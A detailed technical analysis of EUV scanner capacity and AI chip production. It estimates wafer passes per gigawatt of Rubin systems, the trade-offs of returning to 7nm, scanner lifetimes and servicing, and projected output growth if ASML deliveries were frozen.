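The table below breaks down Patel's estimate for a gigawatt of Rubin systems. He gives 20 passes per N3 wafer and a total of about 2 million passes, but no separate figures for the N5 and DRAM wafers. Using 14 passes per N5 wafer and ASML's 2025 average of 5 per DRAM wafer gives almost exactly his total.

| Wafers | Number | Passes each | Total passes | Share |
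|---|---|---|---|---|
| N3 | 55,000 | 20 | 1,100,000 | 54% |
| N5 | 6,000 | 14 (inferred) | 84,000 | 4% |
| DRAM | 170,000 | 5 (inferred) | 850,000 | 42% |
| All | 231,000 | – | 2,034,000 | 100% |

At the output per scanner that Patel assumes, the EUV passes for a gigawatt of data centre would keep 3.4 scanners busy for a year, which he rounds to 3.5. Those scanners cost about $1.2 billion and the data centre about $50 billion, so each pass supports roughly $25,000 of data centre. If EUV became the limit, AI companies could afford to pay a lot to save passes.

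The next table changes one wafer count or pass count at a time.

| Change | Million passes | Scanners |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 25 passes per N3 wafer, as on the first N3 process | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| Half as many N3 wafers | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Twice as many N5 wafers | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 10 passes per DRAM wafer, the top of ASML's 2030 range | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| Half as many DRAM wafers | 1.6 | 2.7 |

The number of N3 wafers is the least certain figure. SemiAnalysis calculated that about 109,000 N3 wafers, a quarter of those meant for smartphones in 2026, could instead make 0.7 million Rubin processors, or 6.4 per wafer. At that rate, 55,000 wafers would make about 350,000 processors, with 2.8 kilowatts of data-centre capacity for each. That is plausible once cooling and other equipment are included. But both estimates come from Patel's firm, so their agreement shows only that they are consistent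 with each other.

Judging by chip area, a wafer should make about 22 Rubin processors at a 67% yield, so 350,000 processors would need only 16,000 wafers. Other N3 chips in the system, including the Vera processors, network switches and chips for optical links, must use some of the remaining 39,000 wafers in the estimate. They seem unlikely to need all of these, unless the estimate allows for poor early yields. The true number of N3 wafers could therefore be perhaps half the estimate, in which case memory would account for 57% of the passes.

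High-bandwidth memory (HBM) probably takes more than half of the DRAM wafers. Each Rubin processor has 288 gigabytes of HBM and shares the 1,536 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM attached to a Vera processor equally with one other Rubin. SemiAnalysis estimates that HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per bit as ordinary DRAM. At four times, HBM would use about 60% of the DRAM wafers and a quarter of all the EUV passes.

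DRAM makers hope to stack memory cells vertically by the end of the decade or soon after. Patel expects this 3D DRAM to store far more bits per EUV pass, though factories would need extensive new equipment to make it.

### The case for returning to 7 nanometres

The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, asked Dylan Patel why the industry could not respond to an EUV shortage by making AI chips at 7 nanometres, as China does. He noted that Nvidia's B100 is only about three times as fast as the A100 with 16-bit numbers. Part of that gain comes from design improvements that engineers could also make on the older process. He supposed the world could make as many 7-nanometre wafers as 3-nanometre ones, about 150,000 a month, and suggested they might supply another 50 or 100 gigawatts.

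The comparison with the B100 understates his case, because the B100 contains two large chips and the A100 only one. But the capacity he suggests looks too high. Matching the compute of one gigawatt of Rubin systems would take roughly 109,000 to 158,000 N7 wafers, even if the N7 chips were equally well designed. At 150,000 wafers a month, N7 could supply the equivalent of 11 to 17 gigawatts of Rubin systems a year if every wafer went to AI and the chips worked together without losses. Because N7 is less efficient, the N7 systems would draw about 25 to 36 gigawatts.

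This would still be a large addition compared with the roughly 20 gigawatts Patel expects the United States to add in 2026. The N7 processors would use no EUV passes, so a freeze on EUV scanners would not stop chipmakers from expanding N7 production.

For a given amount of compute and memory, total EUV use varies very little among N5, N3E and N2. Matching a Rubin gigawatt takes 1.9 to 2.2 million EUV passes on any of them. Moving the N3 chips to N7 would cut the total by 54%, to about 0.93 million passes, nearly all of them for memory.

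### The cost of using more chips

Patel replied that operations per second are a poor guide to performance because large models run on many chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, served one of its models from groups of 160 processors. Data moves at tens or hundreds of terabytes per second within a chip, about one terabyte per second between chips in a rack, and about a tenth of a terabyte per second between racks. An older process puts less compute on each chip, so more of the data crosses the slower links, which also use more power.

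He gave Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations as an example. Blackwell performs two to three times as many operations per second as Hopper, but its performance is about 20 times as high when both serve DeepSeek's model or Kimi K2.5 at 100 tokens (word fragments) per second.

This is good evidence that links and system design matter, but weaker evidence against older nodes. As Patel pointed out, Nvidia makes both generations on the same process node, so a smaller process cannot explain the gap. In a separate interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI’s Real 100x*, he credits the largest gains to designing hardware and software together. Engineers could bring some of those improvements to N7, as he accepts, but he says some of Rubin's features would be impossible on that node even in a new design.

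The gap also depends on how quickly users want answers. Patel estimates that Anthropic could cut the price of its Opus 4.6 model by a factor of four or five by running it at half the speed. He doubts customers want slow models, since a task that takes hours would take a day. In a severe shortage, however, some would probably accept the delay, and systems with slower links would lose less of their performance.

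Memory limits how much performance an N7 system can lose before it stops saving EUV. If poor communication meant that the system needed twice as many processors for the same useful work, each with its usual memory and supporting chips, its EUV use would double from 0.93 million passes to 1.87 million, only 8% less than the Rubin system's. If it needed more than about 2.2 times as many processors, it would use more EUV than the Rubin system. The public evidence does not show whether a well-designed N7 system would stay below that limit.

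Designers would also have to give each N7 chip less memory than a Rubin chip. Even without communication losses, the N7 system needs two to three times as many processors as a Rubin system, so with equal memory per chip, the extra DRAM would use up most or all of the saving. Packaging several N7 chips together, as Huawei has done with its Ascend processors, would help with communication. But companies can package 3-nanometre chips in the same way, so this would not necessarily close the performance gap.

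### When electricity is scarce

A shortage of electricity favours the newest node. By TSMC's figures, N2 does about three times as much work per watt as N7 at the same clock speed. An N7 system with as much compute as a one-gigawatt Rubin system would draw about 2.2 gigawatts if its total power use rose in proportion to its transistors' power use. It would draw more if it needed extra links.

SemiAnalysis found that Nvidia's Blackwell-based GB200 NVL72 performs 2.6 times as many operations per watt as Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which connects 384 processors. The difference between N7 and N5 would explain a factor of only about 1.4. The rest probably comes from Huawei's process and chip design, along with its optical network, which uses 14 transceivers per processor.

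Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang argues that countries with plenty of energy can accept this. In an interview quoted by bsbarkur (2026), in *YouTube Research*, he said that China could "gang up more chips even if they're seven nanometer". He was arguing against export controls on chips that his company wants to sell. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, accuses Huang of inconsistency for calling Nvidia's chips far better while saying that China can manage with more of its worse ones. Both claims can be true if power is cheap enough, but the weaker chips still need memory.

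### When memory is scarce

Memory is already in short supply. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Methodology* that four American chip designers used 97% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the last quarter of 2025, but only about 10% of advanced logic capacity over the whole year. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027 and reports that customers have offered to pay for SK hynix's EUV scanners.

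The best node then depends on the workload. Training and reading long prompts require many calculations for each byte of memory traffic, so they favour the newest node, which puts the most compute beside each memory stack. Generating text often leaves the processor waiting for memory. A Rubin processor can perform nearly 800 operations on 8-bit numbers in the time it takes to read one byte. Generating one token takes about two operations for each 8-bit parameter in use, so answering 100 requests together takes about 200 operations per byte read. With an equally fast memory connection, an N7 chip of the same size could perform 200 to 400 operations per byte, which would be enough to keep up.

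Replacing HBM with ordinary DRAM would yield up to four times as many bits per wafer, but data transfer would be so much slower that the processor would be idle most of the time. By Patel's figures, an HBM4 stack transfers about 2.5 terabytes per second, while ordinary DRAM connected along the same length of chip edge transfers 0.064 to 0.128.

Cerebras avoids HBM by keeping the model in SRAM on its wafer-sized processor. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), the processor has 44 gigabytes of SRAM and can move data at 21,000 terabytes per second. It performs 125 petaflops at 16 bits when it can skip zeros in the data. If it runs at half that rate without skipping zeros, the processor, which is made on N5, gives about 4.5 petaflops per EUV pass, compared with 3.1 for the H100 even before counting the H100's memory. OpenAI has agreed to use 750 megawatts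 of Cerebras systems through 2028.

For designs like this, N5 may be the best EUV node. Its SRAM is as dense as N3E's but needs fewer passes. TrendForce reports that N2's SRAM is 11% denser than N3's, but with 20–25 passes per wafer, N2 would still provide 22–38% less SRAM per pass than N5.

The drawback is that a large model needs many wafers just to run. A model with a trillion 8-bit parameters would fill the SRAM of 23 Cerebras processors, which together take about 320 EUV passes to make. Four Rubin processors have enough HBM to hold it. By Patel's estimate, they take about 23 passes in total, including those for memory and supporting chips.

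## How long scanners last and what keeps them running

Every estimate of growth under a delivery freeze assumes that the installed scanners keep running, because chipmakers could not replace any that stopped. With ASML's parts and service, the fleet would probably lose about 1% of its machines a year, which upgrades and fuller use could easily offset. Without them, output could fall sharply within a few years, because parts of the EUV light sources wear out and ASML supplies the replacements.

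### Why owners stop using a scanner

Some scanners wear out when a part fails and replacing it would cost more than the machine is worth. Others lose support because nobody still makes a part or knows how to repair it. An owner may also remove a working scanner because a newer one would earn more in the same floor space. An NXE:3800E rated at 230 wafers per hour can do the work of two original NXE:3400Bs.

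Chipmakers already clear out older equipment to make room for newer production. TrendForce cites reports that TSMC was considering moving tools for older nodes from Taiwan to a Singapore factory run by its affiliate Vanguard, and using the freed space for 2- and 3-nanometre production. *TSMC offloads older tools to VIS as it repurposes fabs for next-gen tech* (Chen and Hsiao, 2025) reports that TSMC finalized plans in November 2025 to sell equipment to Vanguard.

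A new scanner can also go unused if its owner changes strategy. The American chipmaker GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7-nanometre process in 2018 because it had too few customers, although it had already installed at least one EUV scanner in New York State, according to IEEE Spectrum's *GlobalFoundries Halts 7-Nanometer Chip Development*.

A freeze would remove most of the economic reason to retire a scanner, since the owner could not buy a faster one. Even a slow machine would be very valuable. An NXE:3400B running at 36% of its rated speed, the 2022 average for working scanners, completes about 350,000 passes a year. By Patel's figures, that is enough to make the chips for a sixth of a gigawatt of data centre capacity, which costs more than $8 billion to build. An owner with no use for the machine would sell it, and the only output lost would be from the months it takes to move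 it.

### The record for older machines

At the end of 2025, 95% of the systems ASML had sold over the previous 30 years were still in use, according to the company's annual report (ASML 2025). If ASML had sold the same number every year, those systems would be 15 years old on average, and a 5% loss would mean that about 0.35% went out of use each year. Sales have grown, so the average age is lower and the annual loss is probably closer to 0.5%.

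The oldest large group of scanners is the PAS 5500, a DUV model that ASML launched in 1991. *Revitalization through refurbishment* (Powers, 2023) reports that about 1,800 of them, or 95%, were still working in 2023. They remain in use partly because many chips for cars, sensors and other products do not need finer features, so owners have little reason to replace the scanners.

These figures include machines that ASML has extensively rebuilt. ASML's *Three decades of PAS 5500* counts some that survive only "as the recycled heart of a new system". The figures also don't show how many wafers the old machines expose or how much their owners spend on repairs.

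Scanners need continuous work to keep running. About ten years ago, ASML started a programme to extend the PAS 5500's life until at least 2035. ASML says it has to deal with electronic parts becoming obsolete, suppliers ending their support and experienced engineers retiring. Its engineers redesign circuit boards, recover lost documentation and reverse-engineer old components.

ASML maintains a supply of more than 2,000 service parts across its DUV machines. It takes some from scanners that customers have shut down, and buys a final batch of others before a supplier stops making them. It redesigns a part only as a last resort. Support eventually ends for some models. About 200 TWINSCAN AT machines are still running, but ASML is managing their end of life and promises only to keep spare parts available for as long as possible.

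### Whether EUV scanners will last as long

For its estimates of carbon emissions, ASML assumes that every system it sells will run for 20 years. It bases this partly on service contracts and the record of older machines, and says that EUV systems offer "limited historical insight" because they are still new.

The fleet is young. By the end of 2022, ASML had shipped 181 scanners of the NXE:3400B and later models, and it sold another 139 low-NA machines over the next three years. The 65 expected for 2026 would bring the total to 385, slightly above the earlier estimate of 375. More than half will be less than four years old at the end of 2026, and only 53 will be seven or older. If each lasted exactly 20 years, none would stop before 2037.

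EUV scanners also have more parts that can fail than DUV machines, including a vacuum system, a droplet generator and a collector mirror. Technicians can replace worn source parts, so these parts don't limit the scanner's life as long as ASML keeps supplying them.

Keeping the scanners running requires a large supply of collectors. If collectors now reach ASML's 2017 goal of 30,000 hours, or 3.4 years of continuous firing, each scanner needs about six over 20 years, and a fleet of 300 scanners uses up to 88 a year. If collectors last only one year, the fleet needs 300 a year.

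ASML already has a repair network that could support an ageing EUV fleet. It reuses 90% of the parts returned from customers and its own factories. The organisation that handles these parts also cleans off tin, which suggests that it processes parts from EUV sources.

The projection optics are more likely to limit a scanner's physical life. They must stay accurate to a fraction of a nanometre while absorbing heat and stray particles, and ASML has not published a lifetime for them. The component shortage that is ending production of the NXE:3600D suggests spare optics for older scanners may become scarce even if ASML continues to support those machines.

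### What happened to the first EUV scanners

ASML has not published what became of its earliest EUV models, but they were so few and slow that even if all of them have stopped, the effect on world output is negligible. WikiChip counts five NXE:3300Bs in one year, apparently 2014, and seven NXE:3350Bs in 2015 and 2016. ASML describes their successor, the NXE:3400B, as its first high-volume EUV system to exceed 100 wafers per hour.

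WikiChip counts 45 NXE:3400Bs shipped from 2017 to 2019. ASML has offered upgrades for these scanners, so their owners have evidently had reason to keep them. Some went directly into research. According to Semiconductor Digest, the Belgian centre imec used one to print lines at a pitch of 24 nanometres and to help resist makers develop new materials. By 2024 imec was using an NXE:3400C to study how to join two exposures for High-NA scanners (imec's *Preparing High NA EUV for high-volume manufacturing*).

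There are signs of a second-hand market for EUV scanners. Moov, a marketplace for used chip equipment, lists an *ASML TWINSCAN NXE:3400B* but gives its age and operating condition as unknown. The listing shows that a dealer sees possible demand but does not prove that anyone has sold a working EUV scanner this way.

According to Powers, all the machines ASML had refurbished as of November 2023 were DUV systems. ASML's *Refurbished systems* also lists only DUV models. This is probably more because EUV scanners are relatively new than because of any technical obstacle. Powers writes that ASML built EUV scanners from modules partly so that it could refurbish them later. ASML refurbished and sold 27 systems in 2025, so it would need to expand this work to rebuild a large EUV fleet. During a freeze, it could reassign people who now assemble new scanners, if the rules allowed such rebuilds.

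### Using older scanners for easier layers

An ageing scanner can remain useful after its precision falls behind, because layers with wider spacing can tolerate larger errors. SemiWiki gives a limit of 2.0 nanometres for misalignment between machines for the NXE:3400B, and the permitted misalignment has more than halved since then.

The NXE:3800E's error limit of 0.9 nanometres is about 4% of the 23-nanometre pitch of N3E's tightest wiring. The table shows the pitch at which each older model's error limit would be the same percentage. These pitches are only a guide, because real tolerances also depend on the design of each layer.

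| Model | Maximum misalignment between machines (nm) | Pitch with the same relative error (nm) |
|---|---|---|
| NXE:3800E | 0.9 | 23 |
| NXE:3600D | 1.1 | 28 |
| NXE:3400C | 1.5 | 38 |
| NXE:3400B | 2.0 | 51 |

Even the NXE:3400B is therefore still useful. The best DUV scanners cannot print a pitch below about 76 nanometres in one exposure, so an old EUV scanner can save several DUV steps on layers with pitches between 51 and 76 nanometres. AnandTech's *GlobalFoundries Stops All 7nm Development* reports that GlobalFoundries had also planned to start with easy layers, using EUV in its second 7-nanometre process only where precision was not critical.

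A factory can use old and new scanners on the same wafer. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3400B* lists alignment with other EUV machines and immersion DUV scanners among the model's features. The factory might print the transistors and lowest wires on an NXE:3800E, then send the wafer to an older machine for a coarser layer.

A few easy layers per wafer would keep the old machines busy. In the fleet estimated for the end of 2026, NXE:3400Bs provide about 7% of rated capacity before upgrades, equal to 1.4 of the 20 EUV passes on a 3-nanometre wafer. Together, the NXE:3400Bs and NXE:3400Cs provide 21%, or about four passes. Older nodes such as N5 and N6 can also use these scanners. The bigger problem is that a company with many old scanners may not have enough easy layers in its own factories.

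### How fast a fixed fleet would shrink

If a fleet loses the same share of its scanners every year and gets no replacements, the number left is:

**scanners left = starting number × (1 − annual loss)^years**

The table starts with 300 scanners. The last column shows how much more each remaining scanner would have to produce after ten years to keep total output constant, if all the scanners were equally productive.

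| Annual loss | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Extra output needed per scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 285 | 271 | 11% |
| 3% | 258 | 221 | 36% |
| 5% | 232 | 180 | 67% |

If ASML keeps supporting the scanners, a reasonable guess is that 1% of them would be lost each year in the first decade. That is two to three times the rate implied by ASML's 95% figure for its older systems, because EUV scanners are more complex. A 3% annual loss would require an unexpected problem, such as optics degrading faster than Zeiss can replace them. At 5% a year, two-fifths of the scanners would be gone within a decade, which is only half the lifetime ASML assumes.

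Assuming a constant rate of loss probably overstates early losses and understates later ones, since machines tend to fail more often as they age. The share of scanners lost also overstates the share of output lost if the oldest stop first. Losing every NXE:3400B would remove about 11% of the estimated fleet but only 7% of its rated capacity.

Retirements matter less while new scanners are still being delivered. Patel expects 700 EUV scanners by the end of the decade. He adds new machines to the current 250 to 300 and subtracts none for retirement. Losing 1% of scanners a year would reduce his total by about 20, and losing 5% a year would reduce it by about 100.

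### If ASML stopped supplying parts and service

These loss rates assume normal service. ASML's service contracts range from full service to parts alone, so some customers can do part of the work themselves. But ASML engineers are closely involved in daily operations. ASML describes a support engineer in Arizona who starts each day with a report on the problems customers have had with their EUV scanners in the past 12 hours. ASML's promises of long-term support are subject to export controls, so governments can already interrupt that support.

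Chipmakers could keep scanners running for a time with parts they had in stock, and they could cannibalize some machines to repair others. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 300 scanners with ten essential modules each, that each module has a 3% chance of failing in a year, and that no replacements are available. If owners never swapped modules, only 65 scanners would still work after five years and 14 after ten. If they could move any working module to any machine, the number of working scanners would depend on the scarcest module, and about 250 would still work after five years and 210 after ten.

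Real owners could not do nearly this well, because many parts fit only one scanner model, competing chipmakers would have to trade with each other, and installing optics or stages requires ASML's tools, software and expertise. But the gap between 65 and 250 is so large that even limited swapping would help considerably.

Swapping parts between scanners helps much less when the parts wear out at about the same rate on every scanner. If collectors last 30,000 hours and are half worn on average when supplies stop, they have an average of about 1.7 years of continuous firing left. Taking collectors from some scanners keeps others running longer, but it doesn't change the fleet's total remaining hours. Droplet generators and laser parts would run short in a similar way.

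A scanner can keep running with a worn collector, but it exposes fewer wafers. In the throughput model, an NXE:3800E with half its normal light exposes 152 wafers per hour instead of 220 at the test dose, a loss of 31%. On a 60 mJ/cm² layer, throughput falls by 38%, from 152 wafers per hour to 94. Chipmakers would therefore keep using dirty collectors as long as the light remained steady enough to print good chips, and would try to clean the collectors or have other companies make new ones.

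China offers a small precedent for maintaining scanners outside ASML's control. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030* mentions reports that Chinese chipmakers have upgraded older DUV systems through the grey market. But DUV machines are much more common than EUV machines and have been in use for decades, so there are more spare parts and more people who know how to repair them. Replacing ASML and Zeiss as suppliers would be far harder for EUV.

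A complete halt to parts and service could therefore cut output by a third or more within about three years, depending mainly on how many source parts chipmakers had in stock. That is a rough guess, since neither ASML nor the chipmakers publish their inventories. Chipmakers that saw such a halt coming would have a strong reason to stockpile.

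## How fast output could grow under a freeze

If deliveries of EUV scanners stopped at the end of 2026, annual wafer passes on the installed machines could plausibly be about 20% above their starting level after one year, 37% after three and 42% after eight. AI compute could grow faster, to about 2.6 times its starting level after eight years, mainly because chip designs would keep improving. With ASML's planned deliveries, wafer passes would instead grow to roughly six times their starting level.

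### The frozen fleet

The calculation assumes that ASML keeps servicing and upgrading scanners, that factories stay at their current nodes, and that AI's share of passes does not change. It starts with the estimated mix of 375 low-NA scanners shipped by the end of 2026. That mix fits Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* for the full year 2025, in which ASML said most low-NA scanners it sold that year were 3800-series. The calculation leaves out high-NA scanners because they do less than 3% of the work.

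If each scanner takes six months to go from shipment to production, 343 of the 375 scanners are working on the day of the freeze and 32 are still being installed. The table assumes that owners have already bought about half of the known upgrades. It uses the throughput model to convert each rated throughput to the throughput at a production dose of 50 mJ/cm².

| Model | Working | Being installed | Rating at the freeze (wafers per hour) | Speed at 50 mJ/cm² | Speed after known upgrades |
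|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3400B | 40 | 0 | 137 | 100 | 100 |
| NXE:3400C | 65 | 0 | 145 | 108 | 122 |
| NXE:3600D | 157 | 8 | 160 | 122 | 148 |
| NXE:3800E | 81 | 24 | 225 | 173 | 177 |

In 2022, working scanners completed 36% of the passes their ratings implied. At that rate, the 343 machines would complete about 180 million passes a year. This is more than the 165 million estimated for 2026 as a whole, because more scanners are working by December than earlier in the year. The starting figure could be wrong by 25%, but that would change the percentage growth very little.

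### The inputs

Where a cell has three values, they apply after one, three and eight years.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanners still to be installed | 32 | 32 | 32 | Announced |
| Scanners lost per year | 3% | 1% | 0.5% | Speculative |
| Upgrades | NXE:3400C to 160, NXE:3800E to 230 | Also NXE:3600D to 185, later NXE:3800E to 260 | Also a 1,000-watt source for the NXE:3800E by year eight | Low: achieved. Central: 185 achieved in a test, 260 announced for new scanners only. High: speculative |
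| Reduction in dose | 0 | 3, 8, 15% | 5, 15, 30% | Achieved in research, speculative in production |
| Gain from fuller use | 2, 5, 5% | 4, 10, 10% | 8, 15, 15% | Speculative |
| EUV passes per wafer | 20 | 20, 19, 18.5 | 20, 18, 16 | Achieved once, with N3E. Further cuts speculative |
| Gain from better yield | 0, 2, 2% | 1, 3, 5% | 2, 5, 7% | Speculative |
| Gain from chiplets | 0 | 0, 5, 10% | 0, 10, 15% | Achieved at AMD, speculative elsewhere |
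| Better chip designs, per year | 2% | 5% | 10% | Achieved since 2022, speculative from here |

Upgrades take time to reach the whole fleet. After one year, owners have installed half of the listed upgrades in the low case, a third of the known ones in the central case and two-thirds in the high case. By year three they have installed all the known ones. NXE:3800Es reach 260 wafers per hour by year three in the high case and between years three and eight in the central one. In the high case, compute per wafer is reduced by 2% by year three and 4% by year eight, because saving that many passes would require looser pitches.

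The estimate of how fast chip design improves output comes from comparing Nvidia's H100 and Rubin processors. Compute per EUV pass rose 47% from the H100 to Rubin when both use 16-bit numbers. Depending on how the newer process affected that figure, design alone contributed between 6% and 53% over four years, or about 1.5–11% a year.

### The results

Each figure is an annual rate, with the rate on the day of the freeze set to 100.

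| Result | Years after freeze | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer passes | 1 | 111 | 120 | 130 |
| | 3 | 110 | 137 | 157 |
| | 8 | 94 | 142 | 183 |
| Finished wafers | 1 | 111 | 120 | 130 |
| | 3 | 110 | 145 | 175 |
| | 8 | 94 | 154 | 229 |
| AI compute, chip designs unchanged | 1 | 111 | 121 | 133 |
| | 3 | 112 | 156 | 198 |
| | 8 | 96 | 178 | 270 |
| AI compute, with better designs | 1 | 113 | 127 | 146 |
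| | 3 | 119 | 181 | 263 |
| | 8 | 113 | 262 | 580 |

In the central case, more than half of the first year's growth in passes comes from finishing the installation of the last 32 scanners. They add 12% because they are faster than the average machine. By year three, owners have also installed the known upgrades and filled most of the idle time they can. After that, passes grow slowly because lost scanners offset much of the gain from further upgrades and lower doses.

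In the low case, passes peak within the first few years and fall below their starting level by year eight. The high case needs nearly everything to go well, including a major retrofit that ASML has never offered. The NXE:3800Es would also have to move their masks almost twice as fast as they do now.

If the freeze also barred all upgrades, the central case would reach about 125 after eight years instead of 142.

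The number of finished wafers depends heavily on the choice of node. ASML projects at least 25 EUV passes per wafer for 2030. If factories moved to processes with 25 passes, the central result after eight years would be about 114 instead of 154, and lower still if doses rose. AI compute would change much less, since the denser chips would make up for most of the lost wafers.

### Why the gains do not simply multiply

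**Power and dose.** A brighter source and a more sensitive resist both shorten the exposure, so each leaves less time for the other to save. At 50 mJ/cm², an NXE:3800E rated at 220 wafers per hour exposes 169. In the throughput model, a 1,000-watt source alone raises that by 40%, and a resist that needs a 30% lower dose alone raises it by 21%. Together they raise it by 59%, less than the 69% that compounding the two gains would give.

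In the high case, a 1,000-watt source and faster movement would make an NXE:3800E 50% faster at the production dose. But NXE:3800Es are only 28% of the fleet, and older models can take only smaller upgrades, so the high-case upgrades would make the fleet as a whole 29% faster.

Installing upgrades also stops production. A scanner loses 2% of its annual output if it stops for a week, and would lose 15% during an eight-week rebuild. The central case subtracts 1% from each year's output, equivalent to stopping half the scanners for a week. The high case subtracts 2%, enough to cover an eight-week rebuild of one scanner in eight each year.

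The next table applies these corrections to wafer passes after eight years, along with the loss of scanners.

| Calculation | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the separate gains | 120 | 156 | 234 |
| Give each model only the upgrades it can take | 120 | 157 | 202 |
| Apply power and dose to the same exposure time | 120 | 156 | 194 |
| Subtract lost scanners | 94 | 144 | 187 |
| Subtract time spent installing upgrades | 94 | 142 | 183 |

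The central case changes little until the fourth row, because the upgrades assumed for the older models add about as much output as the one for the NXE:3800E. The corrections change optimistic forecasts the most, because those forecasts rely on the upgrades that the fewest machines can receive.

The central case lowers the estimated gain from chiplets more than any other. The estimate of 36–47% more processors from the same EUV passes applies only to designs that still keep cache and I/O on the newest process, so the central case assumes a 10% gain for AI processors as a whole.

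| After eight years | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished wafers, uncorrected | 120 | 169 | 293 |
| Finished wafers, corrected | 94 | 154 | 229 |
| AI compute, uncorrected | 143 | 367 | 949 |
| AI compute, corrected | 113 | 262 | 580 |

### What would limit output next

Faster scanners help only if the rest of the supply chain can handle the extra wafers. In the central case, factories would need to process 45% more wafers after three years.

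**Resist tracks.** Factories connect each scanner to a track, a machine that coats wafers with resist before exposure and bakes and develops them afterwards. The scanner cannot run faster than its track for long. In the central case, an NXE:3800E goes from 173 wafers per hour to about 220 by year eight, so its track would need to run 27% faster. The high case requires about 300 wafers per hour, so chipmakers would probably need new or additional tracks, which a freeze would not stop them from buying.

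**Etching and deposition.** EUV accounts for about 28% of the cost of an N3 wafer and less than 20% for DRAM, according to Patel, so making extra wafers mostly requires other kinds of equipment. He says these machines are also in short supply, but that their supply chains are simpler than ASML's and that makers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research are expanding a lot.

ASML reported very strong growth in its inspection and measurement business in 2026, partly because more complicated nodes require more checks. Cutting exposure doses would add to this work, because factories would need to look for more random printing errors.

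Patel considers cleanroom space the tightest limit in 2026 and 2027. A chip factory takes two to three years to build, and memory makers built none for several years because prices were low. He expects no meaningful new space for memory until late 2027 or 2028. SemiAnalysis reports that TSMC also lacks the space to meet demand for N3 over the next two years.

This shortage could hold back growth in the first year of a freeze, but it should then ease. Chipmakers are constructing buildings for the roughly 195 scanners that ASML plans to deliver in 2027 and 2028. If those scanners never arrived, the buildings could instead hold the tracks, etchers and other machines that existing scanners need to run faster. Wafers would sometimes have to travel between buildings, but TSMC already moves some N3 process steps to other factories to free up capacity.

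**DRAM.** *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that SK hynix and Micron have said the memory shortage will last until 2028 or even 2030. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a particular problem because it no longer earns memory makers clearly better margins than ordinary DRAM. SemiAnalysis expects AI companies would have to pay more than current contract prices to get extra supply.

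Memory also limits how far gains in processors can raise AI compute. DRAM takes about 42% of the EUV passes in Patel's Rubin gigawatt, and better processor designs do not reduce the number of passes it needs. If each unit of compute still needed as much memory as it does today, and DRAM stored no more bits per wafer, AI compute in the central case would reach about 200 after eight years instead of 262. Denser DRAM would recover some of the difference, though ASML expects it to need more EUV passes per wafer.

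**Packaging.** Sources disagree about how much packaging limits output. *The Binding Constraint* (Haubert, 2026) summarises a study by the energy research firm Enverus that names advanced packaging as the main near-term bottleneck. SemiAnalysis argues that the packaging shortage is easing and that wafers are now scarcer. It adds that TSMC has no reason to build more packaging capacity than its N3 wafers can fill, and that customers can turn to other packaging companies or to Intel. Since TSMC plans to expand its CoWoS packaging by 80% a year through 2027, packaging could probably keep up with the 27% growth in AI compute in the central case's first year.

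Cleanroom space would therefore probably limit output first, followed by memory. Both make the high case for year one doubtful, since it requires 30% more wafers before most of the new buildings are ready. The most important factories may also have less idle time to recover, because SemiAnalysis expects N3 lines to run at more than 100% of their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026.

### Moving passes from phones and computers to AI

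Chipmakers could also use a larger share of the passes for AI chips. This could raise AI compute quickly, but the gain would be one-time, since a pass moved from phones to AI cannot be moved again.

According to Haubert, AI used about 20–25% of the world's EUV passes in 2025 and will use about 30% by 2030. Patel's forecast for new capacity in the United States in 2026 implies a similar share, about 24% of the estimated world total. Adding other countries and growth during the year makes 30% a reasonable guess for the end of 2026.

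If AI's share rose from 30% to 45%, AI compute would increase by half, and at 60% it would double. In the central case, AI compute after three years would then be 272 or 362, respectively, instead of 181.

The Enverus study projects that AI's growth will come mainly from added scanners because other customers have already committed to existing capacity. A freeze would rule out most of those additions, so AI companies would have to outbid other buyers when those buyers' contracts ended. Patel also doubts that much more capacity can shift to AI, noting that Nvidia is already the largest customer of both TSMC and SK hynix.

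But other evidence, some of it from Patel himself, suggests that a good deal could still move:

- SemiAnalysis projects that AI will take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.
- Patel says consumer devices still account for more than half of memory demand.
- He projects that annual smartphone sales will fall from about 1.1 billion to 800 million in 2026 and 500–600 million in 2027, as memory prices rise.

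The N3 figures overstate the shift in EUV capacity, because some phone makers are moving to N2, where their chips use at least as many EUV passes. TSMC may also resist a complete shift. Patel says TSMC prefers to supply makers of general-purpose processors first because it regards their demand as more stable than that of AI chip makers.

Memory would limit the benefit here too. SemiAnalysis calculates that a 25% cut in consumer device shipments would free 7% of the world's DRAM, equal in bits to nearly 80% of 2026 HBM demand. But HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per bit, so the freed wafers would increase HBM supply by only 20–27%. A 50% cut would increase it by about 40–53%. Raising AI compute by half would therefore require a collapse in consumer sales, AI systems with less memory, or memory makers shifting wafers from ordinary server memory to HBM.

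### Comparison with planned deliveries

The table compares the central case with a world in which ASML delivers 85 low-NA scanners in 2027 and 110 a year from 2028. New scanners start production six months after delivery, and those delivered from 2031 run at a rated 330 wafers per hour. Both worlds have the same improvements in doses, scanner use, passes per wafer and chip design. The delay is how much earlier the world with deliveries reached the central case's output.

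| Years after freeze | Passes, frozen | Passes, planned deliveries | Delay (years) | AI compute, frozen | AI compute, planned deliveries | Delay (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 138 | 0.4 | 127 | 146 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 137 | 263 | 2.0 | 181 | 347 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 142 | 630 | 6.9 | 262 | 1,160 | 5.7 |

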